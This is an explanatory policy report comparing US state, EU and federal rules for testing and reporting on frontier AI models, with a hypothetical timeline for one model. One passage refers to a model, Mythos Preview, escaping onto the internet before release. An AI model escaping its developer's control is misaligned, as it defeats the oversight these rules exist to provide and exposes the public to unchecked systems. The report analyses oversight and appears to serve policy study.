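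New York's law takes effect on the same day. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law now shares key definitions with California's. The largest developers must publish and follow frameworks, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, while other summaries give $3 million for repeat violations.

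The main difference is that a new office inside the department can write rules. If summaries of risk assessments are too vague, the office may be able to demand more detail without a new law.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the law's duties copy California's, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. The duties take effect in two stages, with the framework and the audit in the second, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

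The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire a third party each year to audit whether they have followed the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and honest statements. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking and copying.

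The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and what information the auditor saw. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials also get the redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full evidence.

An audit like this is well suited to checking a company's account of its testing against its records, but it does much less to establish what the model can do. If a system card says that testers made 30 attempts at each hacking task on the released model, an auditor could find from the company's logs that they made ten attempts on an earlier checkpoint. But a company that honestly reports a weak test has complied with the law if its framework allowed that test, even if the test missed a dangerous ability.

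The rules on independence are stricter than those for most voluntary evaluations. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot tie payment to the result. The section on audits does not specify whether a large commercial relationship counts as a financial interest. This could matter for a firm such as Accenture, which is both Anthropic's evaluator and its customer. The developer also chooses the auditor, so it can replace a demanding one the following year.

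Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these contain little about AI. In Illinois, there is until 2028 to develop more specific standards. Without them, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same company had substantially complied.

### Europe's rule on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

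The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail how a developer can show that it meets these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Most of the leading American developers signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during a model's development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more people get access. Before release, they send the AI Office a report on the model that includes their reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

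For these risks, the code also requires developers to have the model tested by qualified, independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer does not need them if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and found no one suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

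Both exceptions could be wide in practice. The developer is the first to judge whether two models are similarly safe, and a surprising new ability could make that judgement wrong. Qualified testers are scarce, so a developer might also truthfully report that it had found none. The AI Office can challenge either claim, demand information, get access to a model and run its own evaluation. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

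European fines can also be far larger. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a European fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, while the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation would be 0.002%. A developer that expected a new model to earn tens of millions of dollars a day would lose little by breaking the Illinois law, apart from the embarrassment of a court case.

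### The voluntary American tests for hacking

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

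The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, which would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important systems. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

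The 30 days end with the release to partners, which may come well before public release. If a developer gave partners access on 1 June and the public access on 1 July, the government could have the model from 2 May. It could have much less time with the model, because 30 days is a maximum.

Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's role, even though joining the framework is voluntary. The NSA must build its tests regardless of what companies do. It can presumably run them on any model it can buy or download, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model.

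Companies were already under pressure to take part. In late June, the White House publicly urged Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models for review, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The government could also influence developers in other ways, such as through its control over who got early access to their new models.

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but little of what they settled is public. Two days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official had confirmed the tests would measure hacking ability but had not said what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would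 start using it.

Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies faced a lawsuit by early September, amid criticism of this secrecy. A coalition of groups from the left and right also wanted the government to publish the framework.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, for the same reasons that developers keep their test questions private. But the government could say how many models it had tested, how long it had access to each one and whether the developer changed anything as a result, all without revealing any test questions.

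The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a developer could join the framework and comply fully without telling the government anything about a model's ability to help make a biological weapon.

### Proposals for compulsory federal testing

In December 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

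Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which employs experts in nuclear weapons and runs some of the world's fastest computers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over information on request, which could include the model's weights and training data. A company that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

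The bill would let developers deploy a model only if they took part in the programme, but it would not require a particular score. This is cautious, given how little agreement there is about what score would make a model safe. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Developers would find the bill's daily fine harder to treat as a cost of doing business than the one-off penalties in state law. The bill has not become law, and compulsory testing would go against the approach of Executive Order 14409.

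### How the rules would apply to one model

In a hypothetical case, a large American developer is training a model in early 2027. On 4 January, a checkpoint starts breaking into well-defended test networks without human help. Staff begin using the finished model on 1 February, and the company releases it to selected partners and the public in the United States and Europe on 15 March. No incident occurs, and the company sends California and Illinois its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

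| Rules | When someone outside must first hear of the ability | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 March, 70 days after the discovery | The public, through the transparency report |
| New York | 15 March at the latest | The public |
| Illinois | 15 March | The public |
| EU, if the company signed the code | About 15 February if outside evaluators get 20 business days, otherwise by 15 March | Evaluators, then the AI Office |
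| Executive Order 14409 | Never, but as early as 13 February if the company takes part and offers the full 30 days | US government |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, if it were law | Before release | Department of Energy |

The summaries of internal-use risk arrive on 31 March, 16 days after everyone else has learned of the ability, partly through bad luck. If the company's reporting date were random within a three-month cycle of 91 days, it would fall during the 42 days of internal use about 46% of the time. In those cases, the company would have to send whatever assessment it had completed by that date. But a summary sent on the second day of internal use could miss almost everything the staff noticed later.

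The EU probably hears of the model first. The company would have known before training finished that training would pass 10^25 operations, and it had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. But the notice is about computing power, so the Commission can receive it before anyone knows that the model can hack. The Act doesn't require a separate notice when the company finds out.

The rules are weakest when a company keeps a model for its own use, which it might do because it finds the model too useful or too dangerous to share. The transparency report, the outside evaluation before release and the 30 days of government access are required only if the company releases the model. California and Illinois would still receive their confidential summaries on 31 March. It is much less clear how far the European duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

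The Illinois audit comes last, and in this example no auditor has to examine the company before 2028. By then, the model may be several generations old. If the auditor looked back to January 2027, the audit could still reveal that the company had misdescribed what it knew at that time.

### A compulsory test before release

One reason to require tests by law is that some companies do little voluntarily, such as those that publish no results from dangerous-capability tests. A law could make every developer above a certain size run these tests. It could also guarantee outside testers a minimum number of days for testing and stop developers from excluding them, as AISI was excluded in September.

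Release is also a convenient point for a legal duty because it has a clear date and is hard to hide. For models whose weights anyone can download, the moment before release is the developer's last chance to add safeguards or decide against releasing, so later testing is of little use.

Critics can reply that the science does not yet support a pass mark, as the AI Security Institute acknowledged in 2024. If a government approved a model after a two-week test that missed a dangerous capability, the public might become more confident without good reason, and the developer could point to the approval when something went wrong.

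This objection is strong against a licence but weak against a duty to test and report, because a government can require the test, publish the main result and state that the model may be able to do more than the testers saw. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill leans towards such a duty by penalising companies for avoiding the programme rather than for having models that score badly. But if the law does not specify what happens after an alarming result, that decision goes back to the developer.

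### Starting the duty during training and internal use

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, which implies that a test at release comes too late. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, staff can misuse it, and the model can take harmful actions while working on the company's own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute also argued in October 2026 for checks during training and internal use.

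The events of 2026 support the case for earlier checks. Even a perfect test on the day before release would not have prevented Mythos Preview's escape onto the internet or the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier checks also give a developer more options, since delaying internal access by a week is easier than withdrawing a tool that hundreds of engineers already rely on.

It is hard in practice to define when the duty begins. A training run produces many checkpoints, and a company may have dozens of experimental models that nobody will use for real work. Testing each of them thoroughly would occupy scarce experts and teach them little. A model also changes between checkpoints, so an early test can be out of date within weeks.

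These problems look manageable if the law requires testing at a few set moments instead of constantly. SB 53 already refers to a decision to use a model "extensively internally", and Anthropic treated opening Mythos Preview to its staff as a distinct step with its own 24-hour review. The EU code lets developers choose trigger points in advance. A law could require a light automated test when training reaches a set amount of compute and a fuller test before wide internal use.

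A less burdensome option is to require developers to notify a government body when a test during training shows that a model has crossed one of their own capability thresholds. The deadline could be, say, the 72 hours Illinois allows for reporting an incident. In the imagined case, officials would hear on 7 January instead of 15 March, and the company would not have to delay anything. The notice could be as brief as the ones Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to send each other.

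A company might respond by setting its thresholds higher or testing less during training, so that it had nothing to report. An annual audit could catch some of this, because an auditor could see when the company had changed its thresholds and which tests it had stopped running. The government would also need people who could understand a notice and keep it secret. If a notice about an exceptional hacking model leaked, spy agencies would know which company to target.

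### Delay and the gap between private and public models

A longer test before release could also make the situation inside companies worse. While outsiders wait, the company's staff keep using the model, including to build the next one. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and releases each one six weeks later. The public then has either the company's newest model or the one before it. If a compulsory test extended the wait to 18 weeks, the public would always be one or two models behind.

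A wider gap has several drawbacks. Users, journalists and independent researchers would learn less about what current AI can do, because they would only have older models. Companies that defend computer networks would wait longer for tools that could help them. A developer whose AI speeds up its research would also gain more from each week of delay, since METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a week now brings more progress than it did a year or two ago.

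The objection applies to tests that delay release while internal use continues. It is much weaker if outside testers start when staff begin using the model. Six weeks contain 30 business days, so a 20-day evaluation fits if it begins within the first ten. The testers would have to accept a version that might still change, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, and repeat the most important tests at the end.

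Testing that begins when a company starts using a model internally would therefore address two complaints about release tests. It would also be harder for the company, which would have to share the model with outsiders while it is still fixing problems and when secrecy is most valuable commercially.

### Setting the standard and judging against it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Because the standard is classified, a developer that disagreed would have trouble explaining why in public. The paper also criticises the lack of published criteria for choosing trusted partners, whose early access could be very valuable.

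As a remedy, it proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. They have secure buildings, experience in cybersecurity and existing contracts with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government officials would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

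An extra assessor takes time, which matters when the whole window is at most 30 days. The paper argues that the added time is manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities. Its argument about independence from the government is less convincing. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of the centres, so an assessor might hesitate to tell an important client that its test was poor. Still, a second technical team would probably catch errors that a single agency would miss, even if it could not stop an agency determined to get the result it wanted.

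The state laws also leave developers largely to judge themselves. In California, the developer writes its framework, chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed a line. The state steps in only if the company breaks its own rules or misleads people. Illinois will have a separate auditor check compliance, but the auditor has to use the standard that the company wrote. The EU comes closest to dividing these jobs. Outside experts drafted its code, developers and evaluators run the tests, and an office can question both.

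### Whether binding rules slow innovation

The White House opens its order by saying it will not hold back American AI with "overly burdensome regulation". Levi and colleagues warn companies about an emerging patchwork of state laws, which do differ. A developer could have to report the same event within 72 hours in Illinois and within 15 days in California, and the two states count the time from slightly different moments. A fixed waiting period would also do more harm in AI than in most industries, because a month can be a large part of the time a model stays competitive.

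So far, the duties in force require little that the biggest developers weren't already doing. SB 53 accepts an ordinary system card as a transparency report, and its main duties don't apply to companies with revenue of $500 million or less. By December 2026 it had been in force for more than eleven months, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both released several major models in that time. This shows that developers can release models quickly under a light reporting law, but it is little evidence of what a compulsory 20-day test would do.

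To reduce duplication, Illinois lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify, because it requires neither. Many companies prefer a single federal law, which would spare them from dealing with three states. How much protection it gave would depend on whether Congress copied the strictest state's law or the most lenient.

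Voluntary rules can also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) complains that big developers had seen the government's framework while those that release open models had mostly been left out. A small company cannot prepare for a test it is not allowed to read about. With published rules and a clear size threshold, it would at least know when it had to comply and what it had to do.
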